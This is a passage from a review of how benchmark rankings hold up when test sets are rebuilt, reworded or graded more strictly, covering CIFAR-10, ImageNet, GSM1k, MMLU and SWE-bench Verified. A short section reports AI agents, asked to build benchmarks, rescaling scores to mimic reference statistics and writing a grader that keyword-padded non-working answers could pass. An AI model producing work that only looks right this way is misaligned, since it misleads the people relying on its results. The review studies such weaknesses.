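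They also removed the relevant documents that had entered the original pools only through manual runs, in which a person had helped with the search. Even after they added back the documents that the new pools recovered, over 1,000 relevant documents were missing, about a fifth of the total. Tau on MAP was still 0.982. The manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed ahead without those documents, most of which the automatic runs had not retrieved anyway.

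On a single topic, a small change in score could move a system many places in the ranking. Topic 432 had 28 known relevant documents and gained four more. One neural run's average precision on that topic rose from 0.002 to 0.019, which moved the run up 53 places because most of the automatic systems had scored close to zero.

The three neural systems ranked 51st, 84th and 96th of the 134 runs on the expanded judgments. The experiment is good evidence that TREC-8 is a fair test of these three systems, but it couldn't show whether the collection would distinguish between strong neural systems at the top of the ranking.

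## Test sets rebuilt from scratch

When new assessors re-judged the TREC collections, the documents and search requests stayed the same. In a more thorough check, researchers replace those too by following the benchmark's original instructions to collect an entirely new test set. Nobody can have tuned an existing model to the new items, so any advantage from familiarity with the old ones should disappear.

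### New photographs for old categories

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. After so long, the best designs might have scored well partly because they suited those particular test images.

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Its creators took them from a larger collection by keyword. To build a new test set, Recht and colleagues went back to that collection and matched CIFAR-10's share of pictures under each keyword. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates, another removed the doubtful ones, and the team kept about 2,000.

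To build a new test set for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr. They showed each one to at least ten paid crowd workers, who ticked the images they thought belonged to a given category. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency. The workers also saw some of the old test images, and for each category the researchers chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old images.

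Every model scored lower on the new images. The 34 CIFAR-10 models lost between 3 and 15 points, and the neural networks tested on ImageNet lost about 11 to 14. But the order hardly changed. The published rankings give a rho of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 and 0.997 for the 67 ImageNet models, and no model moved more than five places.

The gaps between models were wider on the new test sets. The slope of new accuracy on old was 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). Individual models deviated little from these fitted lines. Their deviations, calculated from the published scores, have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 among the ImageNet networks. Chance in which images were chosen would alone give a single score a standard error of about that size.

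Recht and colleagues took the slopes as evidence against overfitting. Later models score higher and have had more tuning on the old images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most on the new images, and the slope should have been below 1. They concede that this test would not detect inflation shared equally by all the models.

They also describe the stronger models as more robust, since those models lost fewer points. That may be reading too much into percentages. Their paper includes a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed, old and new scores are related by

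Φ⁻¹(new) = u × Φ⁻¹(old) + v

and u is 1 if the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. Every model then moves the same distance on this transformed scale, although not in percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, the network ranked 27th of the 34 from 93.0% to 84.9%, and the one ranked 30th from 88.5% to 77.5%. These drops are 2.9, 8.1 and 11.0 percentage points, but they are nearly equal on the transformed scale, at 0.45, 0.44 and 0.45. Harder images alone could therefore produce most of the slope of 1.69. The leading models were so close to 100% on the old test that their scores could differ only slightly, and on the new test their scores were further apart.

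### Why the new photographs were harder

It is not obvious why following the same procedure should produce harder images. On CIFAR-10, the new images don't seem to have been harder for people. Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the images from each set that were most difficult for the models, and on average the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

Small changes in how photographs were selected had large effects on ImageNet accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the ten photographs per category that workers had ticked most often. It was 3.2 points lower when they used photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the selection frequencies of the original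 test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. The unfiltered Flickr candidates included many poor images, while the makers of ImageNet had already removed most of theirs. When eight out of ten workers tick both a Flickr photograph and an old ImageNet one, the Flickr photograph's count is therefore more likely to overstate how recognisable it is. Pairing the two makes the new test harder even though the recorded frequencies match.

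If this explanation is right, new workers should select the old images more often than the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. In the original data, matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, which the explanation also predicts.

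After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the wider gaps on ImageNet probably came from the harder photographs. This also slightly weakens the original argument against overfitting. A slope of about 1 still shows no sign of diminishing returns, but it no longer suggests that gains on the original test set bring larger gains on the new one.

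The near-perfect rho did not reveal the bias, and Engstrom and colleagues found it only by measuring the images again. Their correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where nobody had matched selection frequencies.

### Fresh arithmetic problems

With language models, contamination is a more direct worry than tuning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for contamination with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to match GSM8K.

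Human annotators wrote the problems without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a new problem that needed a set number of steps. A second group solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

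They also checked GSM1k's match to GSM8K more carefully than most benchmark makers do. People trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models from before or around the release of GSM8K, which were unlikely to have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

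Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models scored about the same on both sets, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k.

In the image replications, a common shift and a common slope described nearly all of the change. Here, e, the distance of each model from the line, is more interesting. A drop of two or three points in one model means little, because sampling only 1,205 questions gives a score of 60% a standard error of 1.4 points. It is much harder to attribute a whole family falling below the line to chance.

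Contamination would explain why the drops cluster within model families, because related models often share training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Those with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but the Kendall's tau of 0.29 from the same analysis fits a correlation of 0.36 better.

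The relationship between log-probability and the size of the drop is weak. The base version of Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest log-probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low log-probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to correct chains of reasoning but not to the questions themselves. The Llemma models had high log-probabilities and almost no drop, even though their makers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Contamination is therefore probably only part of the explanation for the drops. Developers may also have collected training problems resembling GSM8K or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

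Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why frontier models did well. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems regardless of what they have memorised. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

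We should also expect small drops at the top because leaked questions can raise a model's score only where it would otherwise have failed. Suppose leakage lets every model correctly answer a fifth of the questions it would have got wrong. A model with a true score of 55% then gets 64%, while one with a true score of 95% gets 96%. On fresh questions, the first drops nine points and the second drops one, even though both had the same access to the answers. The small drops of frontier models are therefore weak evidence that their training data were clean, although they are good evidence that the models could do school arithmetic.

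The same example gives a slope of 1.25 when new scores are regressed on old ones, so a slope above 1 doesn't rule out leakage either. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues looked for leaks directly and found that about 8% of the old test pictures were near-duplicates of training pictures, but removing them would lower a score of 93% by only 0.6 points.

### Rebuilding a benchmark by machine

GSM1k took several rounds of paid human work. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that rebuilds a benchmark in one to two hours for about $30. The original benchmark, MMBench, tests models with multiple-choice questions about images. The agents collect recent images from the web and write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for finding the answer. Separate vision tools carry out the plan, and a language model that can't see the image works out an answer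 from their output. The system keeps the question only if the two answers agree. It produced 5,900 questions, and people who checked samples of them found 96% of the answers correct.

Liu and colleagues compared six models on the old and new versions. Rho was 0.83 and Pearson's correlation was 0.89 when scores were averaged over all the tasks, but rho was only 0.43 when each model's score on each task was a separate point. The second rho also depends on whether the tasks that were easy in the old version are still easy in the new one, so it can fall even if the models keep their order within every task. Its low value is still a reason not to use the new version to decide which model is better at a particular skill, such as spatial reasoning.

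For six models, a rho of 0.83 means that the squared rank differences add up to 6, as happens when one model overtakes two others. Whether that is good depends on how well two rebuilt versions agree with each other. Liu and colleagues made a second version, using Qwen models instead of GPT-5 Mini to specify the tasks and find the images, and it also had a rho of 0.83 with the original. The published scores on the two rebuilt versions give a rho of 0.77 between them, so each agrees with the original at least as well as with the other.

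One model accounts for most of the disagreement between the two versions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.0 points higher on the version built with Qwen models and rose from third place to first, while the other five models each scored 2 to 3 points lower. Its score was 3.8 points above the value predicted by the line fitted to the two sets of scores. Models used to build a test may produce questions that suit closely related models, although Qwen2.5-VL, from the same company, lost 3.1 points. The result for one model on one rebuild is only enough to justify testing this idea. It would still be sensible to avoid judging models on a test that closely related models helped to build.

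### Benchmarks written to match a ranking

Zhu and colleagues gave AI agents more freedom. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a grading program that would reproduce the results of a much more expensive benchmark, either Terminal-Bench 2.1 or SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The agent could see the reference scores of seven models and query those models as often as it liked within the time limit. Zhu and colleagues held out three other models, then collected new answers from all ten.

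The table shows the share of model pairs that each generated benchmark ranked correctly, first for pairs of seen models and then for pairs with at least one held-out model. The score error is the average distance from the reference score.

| Reference | Building agent | Pairs right, seen | Pairs right, held-out | rho | Score error (points) | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 0.04 | 27.7 | 0.26 |
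| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 0.30 | 15.3 | 0.88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | −0.18 | 33.6 | 0.12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | −0.06 | 15.8 | 0.06 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 0.47 | 20.7 | 0.64 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | 0.19 | 8.2 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | −0.19 | 18.7 | 3.91 |
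| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 0.14 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 0.29 | 7.9 | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 0.59 | 22.2 | 0.27 |

Together, the ten benchmarks ordered 56% of the seen pairs correctly and 51% of the pairs with a held-out model, where chance would give 50%. A score on 50 pass-or-fail tasks can have a standard error of about 7 points, so some disagreement is unavoidable. A fair comparison would set these results against those from random sets of 50 tasks from the reference benchmark.

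None of the ten rebuilt test sets kept the ranking while losing the spread. Claude Opus 4.7's version of SWE-bench came closest, with a rho of 0.59 and a spread ratio of 0.27. Using rho in place of Pearson's correlation gives a slope of about 0.16, so a ten-point lead on SWE-bench Verified would shrink to less than two points. Model-specific differences would be larger than what remains of the original gaps.

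A test with a small score error can still rank models poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version of SWE-bench had the smallest average error of the ten, at 3.0 points, but it put fewer than half of all model pairs in the right order. If the reference scores are close together, a test that gives every model roughly the average reference score will also have a small error.

The same agent's results also show that agreement with the seen models can be misleading. At one stage it selected nine tasks whose scores matched the reference ranking, then added 31 on which the seen models all scored alike to reach the required number. On the answers it had collected, this benchmark ordered 90% of the seen pairs correctly, with a rho of about 0.97. The final version, with 50 tasks, also reached 90%, but fell to 55% when the same models answered again. Much as with the ImageNet photographs, this is probably because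 the agent chose tasks using a noisy measurement, so part of the original agreement was due to luck.

An agent can also adjust the spread without learning anything about the models. While building its SWE-bench version, GPT-5.4 rescaled the scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the seen models' reference scores. On new answers, the spread ratio was 0.20. Its grading program scored answers on keywords, signs of code and tests, and length. Zhu and colleagues tested it with answers made of the expected keywords, padding and a function that did nothing, and it still gave them high scores.

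## Reworded questions on MMLU and other tests

Rewording a test keeps each question and its answer and changes only the phrasing, so a change in the scores or the ranking should be easier to interpret than when the test set is rebuilt with new questions. Language models can do the rewriting, which makes it practical to reword thousands of questions.

### Synonyms and changed sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences. In SQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the study used 1,000 of these questions. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases. A language model marks the answers against 1,337 criteria, with up to 50 points per case.

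They made two reworded versions of each benchmark. For one, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a grammar parser found sentences whose structure could be changed, such as from active to passive, and Llama rewrote them.

The table shows the average drop in score and the tau between the old and new rankings, with the lower limit of tau's 95% confidence interval. The spread ratios come from the models' published scores. For SQuAD, the drop and the spread ratio use F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

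| Benchmark | Change | Average drop (points) | tau | Lower limit | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MMLU | Structure | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SQuAD | Structure | 2.7 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| AMEGA | Structure | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Replacing words in MMLU with synonyms lowered scores the most but hardly changed the ranking. Only two of the 253 pairs of models swapped places, and the models in each of those pairs had been less than a point apart. On AMEGA, changing the sentence structure lowered the average score by half a point, yet tau was only 0.87.

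The models' scores are much closer together on AMEGA, with a spread of 5.8 points compared with 18.9 on MMLU. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models score between 34.1 and 39.8, so a small change in score can move a model several places. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when questions were reworded with synonyms. The ranks seem to be based on how similar an answer is in meaning to the correct one, and the models originally ranked 8th to 12th all scored between 93.7 and 94.1 on that measure. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed, although its own score fell.

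The same crowding caused the rank changes on *MÖVE*, where rewording the prompts gave an average tau of only 0.62 on individual metrics and 0.68 on the overall score.

AMEGA's ranking may also depend on the model that marks the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded only the marker's instructions, for four models with 100 answers per task. On a version of SQuAD, the average tau between the resulting rankings was 0.18.

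Kostić and colleagues call two rankings strictly equivalent only if tau and its whole confidence interval are above 0.9. SQuAD with synonyms therefore fails despite a tau of 0.93. They conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. Close scores and short tests are a simpler explanation for the changes in ranking. A second rewriting by the same method, as a control for chance, would have shown how much of the change these two factors explain.

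### Two tests of whether scores changed

McNemar's test compares one model's answers to the same questions before and after a change. It ignores questions where the model was right both times or wrong both times. Let m be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and k the number that went from wrong to right. If the change makes no difference on average, m and k should be about equal. The test statistic is

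χ² = (|m − k| − 1)² / (m + k)

and a value above 10.8 corresponds to p < 0.001.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for one such test, which compared Claude Opus 4.5's answers to 83,870 questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong (χ² = 788). Accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, but 5.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

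With enough questions, McNemar's test can detect a very small shift. Substituting synonyms lowered Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score by only 0.9 points, yet the drop was significant (p < 0.001). Qwen3-235B gave 21 fewer exactly correct answers on SQuAD's 1,000 questions, and that drop was not significant.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a shift in scores across the whole panel. It ranks the changes in the models' scores by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the drops and the rises separately. The two sums should be similar if rewording has no systematic effect. On MMLU with synonyms, 22 models fell and one rose by 0.3 points, the smallest change, so the sums are 275 for the drops and 1 for the rise. The shift was significant on all three benchmarks for both kinds of rewriting.

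Neither test checks whether the order of the models changed. If every model had lost exactly eight points on MMLU, both tests would give tiny p-values even though the order would be the same and tau would be 1.

### Why the spread shrank on MMLU

The models' ranks stayed stable on MMLU with synonyms, but their spread fell from 18.9 to 16.3 points. A line fitted to the old and new scores has a slope b of 0.86, and the model-specific part has a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. A floor can produce this pattern of stable ranks and smaller gaps.

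Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so a model that already scores near that level is unlikely to drop much further. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. Gemma-3-270M started at 13.3%, presumably because many of its outputs were not valid answers, and gained 0.3 points. Gemma-3-1B started at 38.8% and lost 2.7 points. Without these three models, the spread ratio is 0.93, so they account for about half the shrinkage.

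The three weak models also help explain a surprising result about model size. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop on MMLU, and concluded that larger models were less robust on that test. The panel's 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the same correlation, but it falls to 0.64 when the three weak models are left out.

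The conclusion reverses if we measure each drop as a share of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 of its 60.5 points above that level, or 16%, while Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 of 41.0, or 24%. The larger model lost a smaller share, although the two drops are nearly equal in percentage points.

On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. Neither benchmark has multiple-choice options to guess from, so weak models' scores could fall further. On AMEGA with synonyms, Gemma-3-270M lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points, which helped raise the spread ratio above 1.

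### Whether the meaning survived

A drop of 7.7 points on MMLU is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reworded questions mean the same as the originals. Kostić and colleagues prompted the rewriting model to preserve meaning and technical terms, and used templates to keep the format consistent. For SQuAD, they also prompted it to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. They report no human check of the rewritten text.

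In the paper's own example, the original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes that answer to "Ladder of necessities" and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Both originals are names of psychological theories, so a student who knew the subject well could still be puzzled by the new options. Part of the drop in scores therefore probably reflects questions damaged by the rewording.

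Romanou and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4o wrote them, and three annotators rated the quality of a sample. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Llama-3.3-70B scored an average of 0.8 points lower on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, when the paraphrases replaced words, compared with a drop of 9.3 points on Kostić and colleagues' version of MMLU. The two figures cover different questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the quality of the rewriting matters a great deal.

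Good paraphrases still lowered some models' scores. When GPT-4o replaced words in the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.1 points and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 4.8.

### Larger and smaller panels

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on MMLU and five other multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then created 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one of the six wordings for each question, much as Voorhees had sampled combinations of assessors.

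Tau between the models' original ranking and their ranking by median paraphrased score was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, though scores mostly fell. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on the typical paraphrased version, five did about the same and one did worse.

A tau above 0.9 was fairly easy to reach with this panel, because average scores ranged from 24%, no better than guessing, to 87%. It is still good evidence that paraphrasing doesn't rank weak models above strong ones, but weaker evidence about the order of the top four, whose averages were between 84% and 87%.

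Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases only indirectly. They point out that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew, and that the first and fifth paraphrases produced the same average accuracy. The number of distinct answers can't fall when more answers are added, so this increase would appear even with bad paraphrases. Equal accuracy shows that the two paraphrases were equally hard, but both could still differ in meaning from the original. Lunardi and colleagues plan to check the paraphrases by hand.

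Romanou and colleagues report much less stable rankings, with a single perturbation changing the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A case counts even if only two neighbouring models swap places, which leaves rho at 0.94 with six models. By that standard, the MMLU ranking with a tau of 0.98 also changed.

In tests without solved examples in the prompt, paraphrasing with synonyms gave an average rank correlation (rho) of 0.87, equivalent to about two swaps between neighbours in the ranking. Adding five blank lines before and after the prompt gave 0.63. These are single runs, so the figures include run-to-run noise.

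Adding meaningless characters to a prompt lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by 16.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 7.2, so the smaller model overtook the larger one. The spread of the six models' average scores grew by 37%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 65% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%, but with this kind of padding around the questions, Qwen fell to 20% and Llama to 49%. The arithmetic was the same, so Qwen's trouble with the format explains the reversal better than a difference in mathematical ability does.

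A change can also ruin the test without altering a question's meaning. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, typos and broken words in the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. Models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run.

### Shuffled answer options

An earlier study reached a more alarming conclusion about MMLU. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the answer options for 11 models, most of them with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Yi-6B fell from 3rd to 9th and tau was 0.56. (Their paper defines a rescaled tau that runs from 0 to 1, but the published scores reproduce 0.56 as ordinary tau.)

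That figure comes from three MMLU subjects with about 300 questions, chosen so that no option referred to another by its position. A score of 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, and many of the models were within one or two points of their neighbours. Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options on all 14,042 questions in their version of MMLU. The scores in their appendix give a tau of 0.89 and a spread ratio of 1.14. Only three pairs of models swapped places, all less than 1.5 points apart on the original. Much of the reordering on the three subjects therefore came from using so few questions.

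Another result from Alzahrani and colleagues does come from the small models. When they always put the correct answer in position A, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 42% to 66%, moving it from last place to first. With the correct answer always in position D, it scored 23%. The model strongly tended to choose the first option, regardless of the question. Yi-34B, which originally ranked first, varied only between 66% and 78% across the four positions.

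Tau was 0.45 when the correct answer was always in position A, and this time the test was long enough to rule out noise as the main cause of the low value. The perturbed benchmark was partly measuring each model's bias toward answering A. The rankings of newer models with a weaker bias would probably have changed less. The original benchmark also had some of this bias, but its correct answers were spread over the four positions, so much of the bias cancelled out.

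### Edits aimed at one model

A change in ranking is also weak evidence against a benchmark if someone chose the edits to produce it. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used software that keeps making small edits to an MMLU question until a chosen model gets it wrong. Without further restriction, the edits tended to lower the other models' scores too. The average gap between the chosen model's drop and the others' was rarely more than 5 points.

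They then added a rule that the other models must still answer correctly. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) applied a similar rule to newer models, with Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as targets. The target's accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points, while the other models used in the search lost at most 4 points and models not used in the search lost at most 10. The method could therefore push any of the three targets down a ranking.

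Some of these edits damaged the questions. The edits that caused errors in Qwen3.5-9B often corrupted an important technical term, while Gemma-3-12B's errors more often came from near-synonyms or changes in tone or capitalization.

This objection is strongest when the person rewording a benchmark can see the models' answers first. Kostić and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to reword the questions. It did not choose edits by their effect on any model's score, and model-specific changes on MMLU were correspondingly small. Llama-3.3-70B was also tested, but it scored only 0.3 points above the fitted line, so it gained no obvious advantage. Fixing the rewriting rules before testing any models is an easy way to avoid the problem.

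### Changed answers behind steady totals

A model's score can stay steady while many of its answers change. Lunardi and colleagues found that, across all six wordings, the average model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this effect with irrelevant text rather than paraphrases. They put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random made-up words before each question. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, and the runs with added text used ten different texts. They calculated how much the chance of a correct answer changed on each question, then averaged the sizes of those changes, ignoring whether they were increases or decreases.

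Random variation would make the average change greater than zero even if the text had no effect. To correct for this, they repeatedly split the answers given without the text into artificial "before" and "after" groups, measured the average change between them, and subtracted it from the original average.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1's total score did not change, but its chance of a correct answer moved by an average of 4.3 points per question after the correction. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall and 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

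Rewording affected different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. This helps explain why rankings stay similar, because unrelated changes in both directions largely cancel out over a long test. Suppose a rewording flips 4% of a model's answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or wrong to right. On 100 questions, four flips typically change the total by two questions, or 2 points. On MMLU's 15,858 questions, about 630 flips typically change it by 25 questions, or less than 0.2 points.

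Someone choosing between models by average accuracy can treat these flips as noise and use a longer test. But the total score and rho are little help in judging whether a model will answer a particular question correctly however a user phrases it.

Romanou and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from such flips and how much comes from differences in question difficulty. Suppose a model always gets 60% of questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and gets the remaining 20% right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The inconsistent questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total. For most of the open-weight models they tested, flips accounted for about half of the variance. Their perturbations included typos and rows of quotation marks, so careful paraphrases alone would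 probably have given a smaller share.

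## Stricter grading on SWE-bench Verified

Stricter grading can change a benchmark even when its tasks and the models' answers stay the same. In March 2026, researchers applied stricter grading to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They published scores for two panels, and rho and the spread ratio are quite different in each.

### How the original tests work

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. It consists of problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of the problem report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a change to the code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), hidden tests then check the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others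 check that the rest of the program still works. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of these tests rejected correct patches, and many issues left out details that the tests depended on. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people looking at each one, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

The review did not remove tests that were too easy to pass. Programmers had written each test to check one particular fix, and an agent's patch can be wrong in ways they hadn't considered. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its x and y inputs. The test only tried inputs with data missing from both, so a patch that raised an error when just one had missing data still passed.

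### How SWE-ABS added tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for gaps like this in all 500 issues. GPT-5 first read each issue, its original tests and the project's own fix, known as the gold patch, and wrote additional tests. It then revised any that depended on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traced which lines affected the changed lines or depended on them, and GPT-5 wrote tests for any that the existing tests had not run.

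In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote faulty versions of the gold patch that still passed the original tests. Language models voted on whether each version was really wrong, and their verdicts matched human labels for 98 of 100 sampled versions. GPT-5 then added tests to catch the wrong versions and relaxed tests that had rejected harmless ones.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on patches that the leaderboard's top 30 agents had submitted by the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. These failures occurred on 251 of the 500 issues, and the first stage alone would have caught failures on 198.

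### What happened to the leaderboard

The average score fell by 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed rank. TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first, although its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%.

The paper's main table gives a rho of 0.82, but its appendix gives 0.79. Rho calculated from the published scores is 0.82 when tied agents are given their average rank and 0.83 with the ranks as printed, which supports the higher value.

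TRAE fell from first place to fifth, although it lost only about ten more patches than the average agent (16.6 points compared with 14.6). This small difference was enough because the agents' original scores were so close together. All 30 scored between 70.4% and 78.8%, so neighbouring agents were on average 0.3 points apart, or one or two issues.

UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, changed the results far less. It also used a language model to write extra tests, and flagged an issue when the gold patch and an agent's patch behaved differently on them. Two authors then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost to their top 30 agents, it rejected 105 patches across 10 issues, and the average score fell by 0.7 points. Rho was 0.98, but 24 of the 30 agents changed rank. At that rho, the squared rank differences add up to roughly 90, so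 those 24 agents typically moved about two places.

The UTBoost paper reports a smaller effect on the ranking. Yu, Zhu and colleagues re-graded 45 agents from the December 2024 leaderboard with their new tests. They also corrected the software that reads the test results, which had misread the names of many tests. They found weak tests in 26 issues and rejected 169 patches in total. This lowered the agents' scores by an average of 0.75 points and changed the rank of only 11 agents.

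The average drop was almost the same in both comparisons, so stricter grading can't explain why 24% of agents changed rank in one and 80% in the other. The 2024 agents' scores were further apart, with the top 13 spanning 8.8 points, compared with 4.4 a year later. The two papers may also have ranked tied agents differently. In either case, the number of agents that changed rank is a poor measure of how much a benchmark has changed.

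### The same re-grading on a wider panel

Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-graded 29 "bash-only" agents. These agents differ mainly in their model, because they all use the same simple software, which lets the model work only through the command line. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. Four of them are also in the top 30, and each has the same original score and the same new score in both lists.

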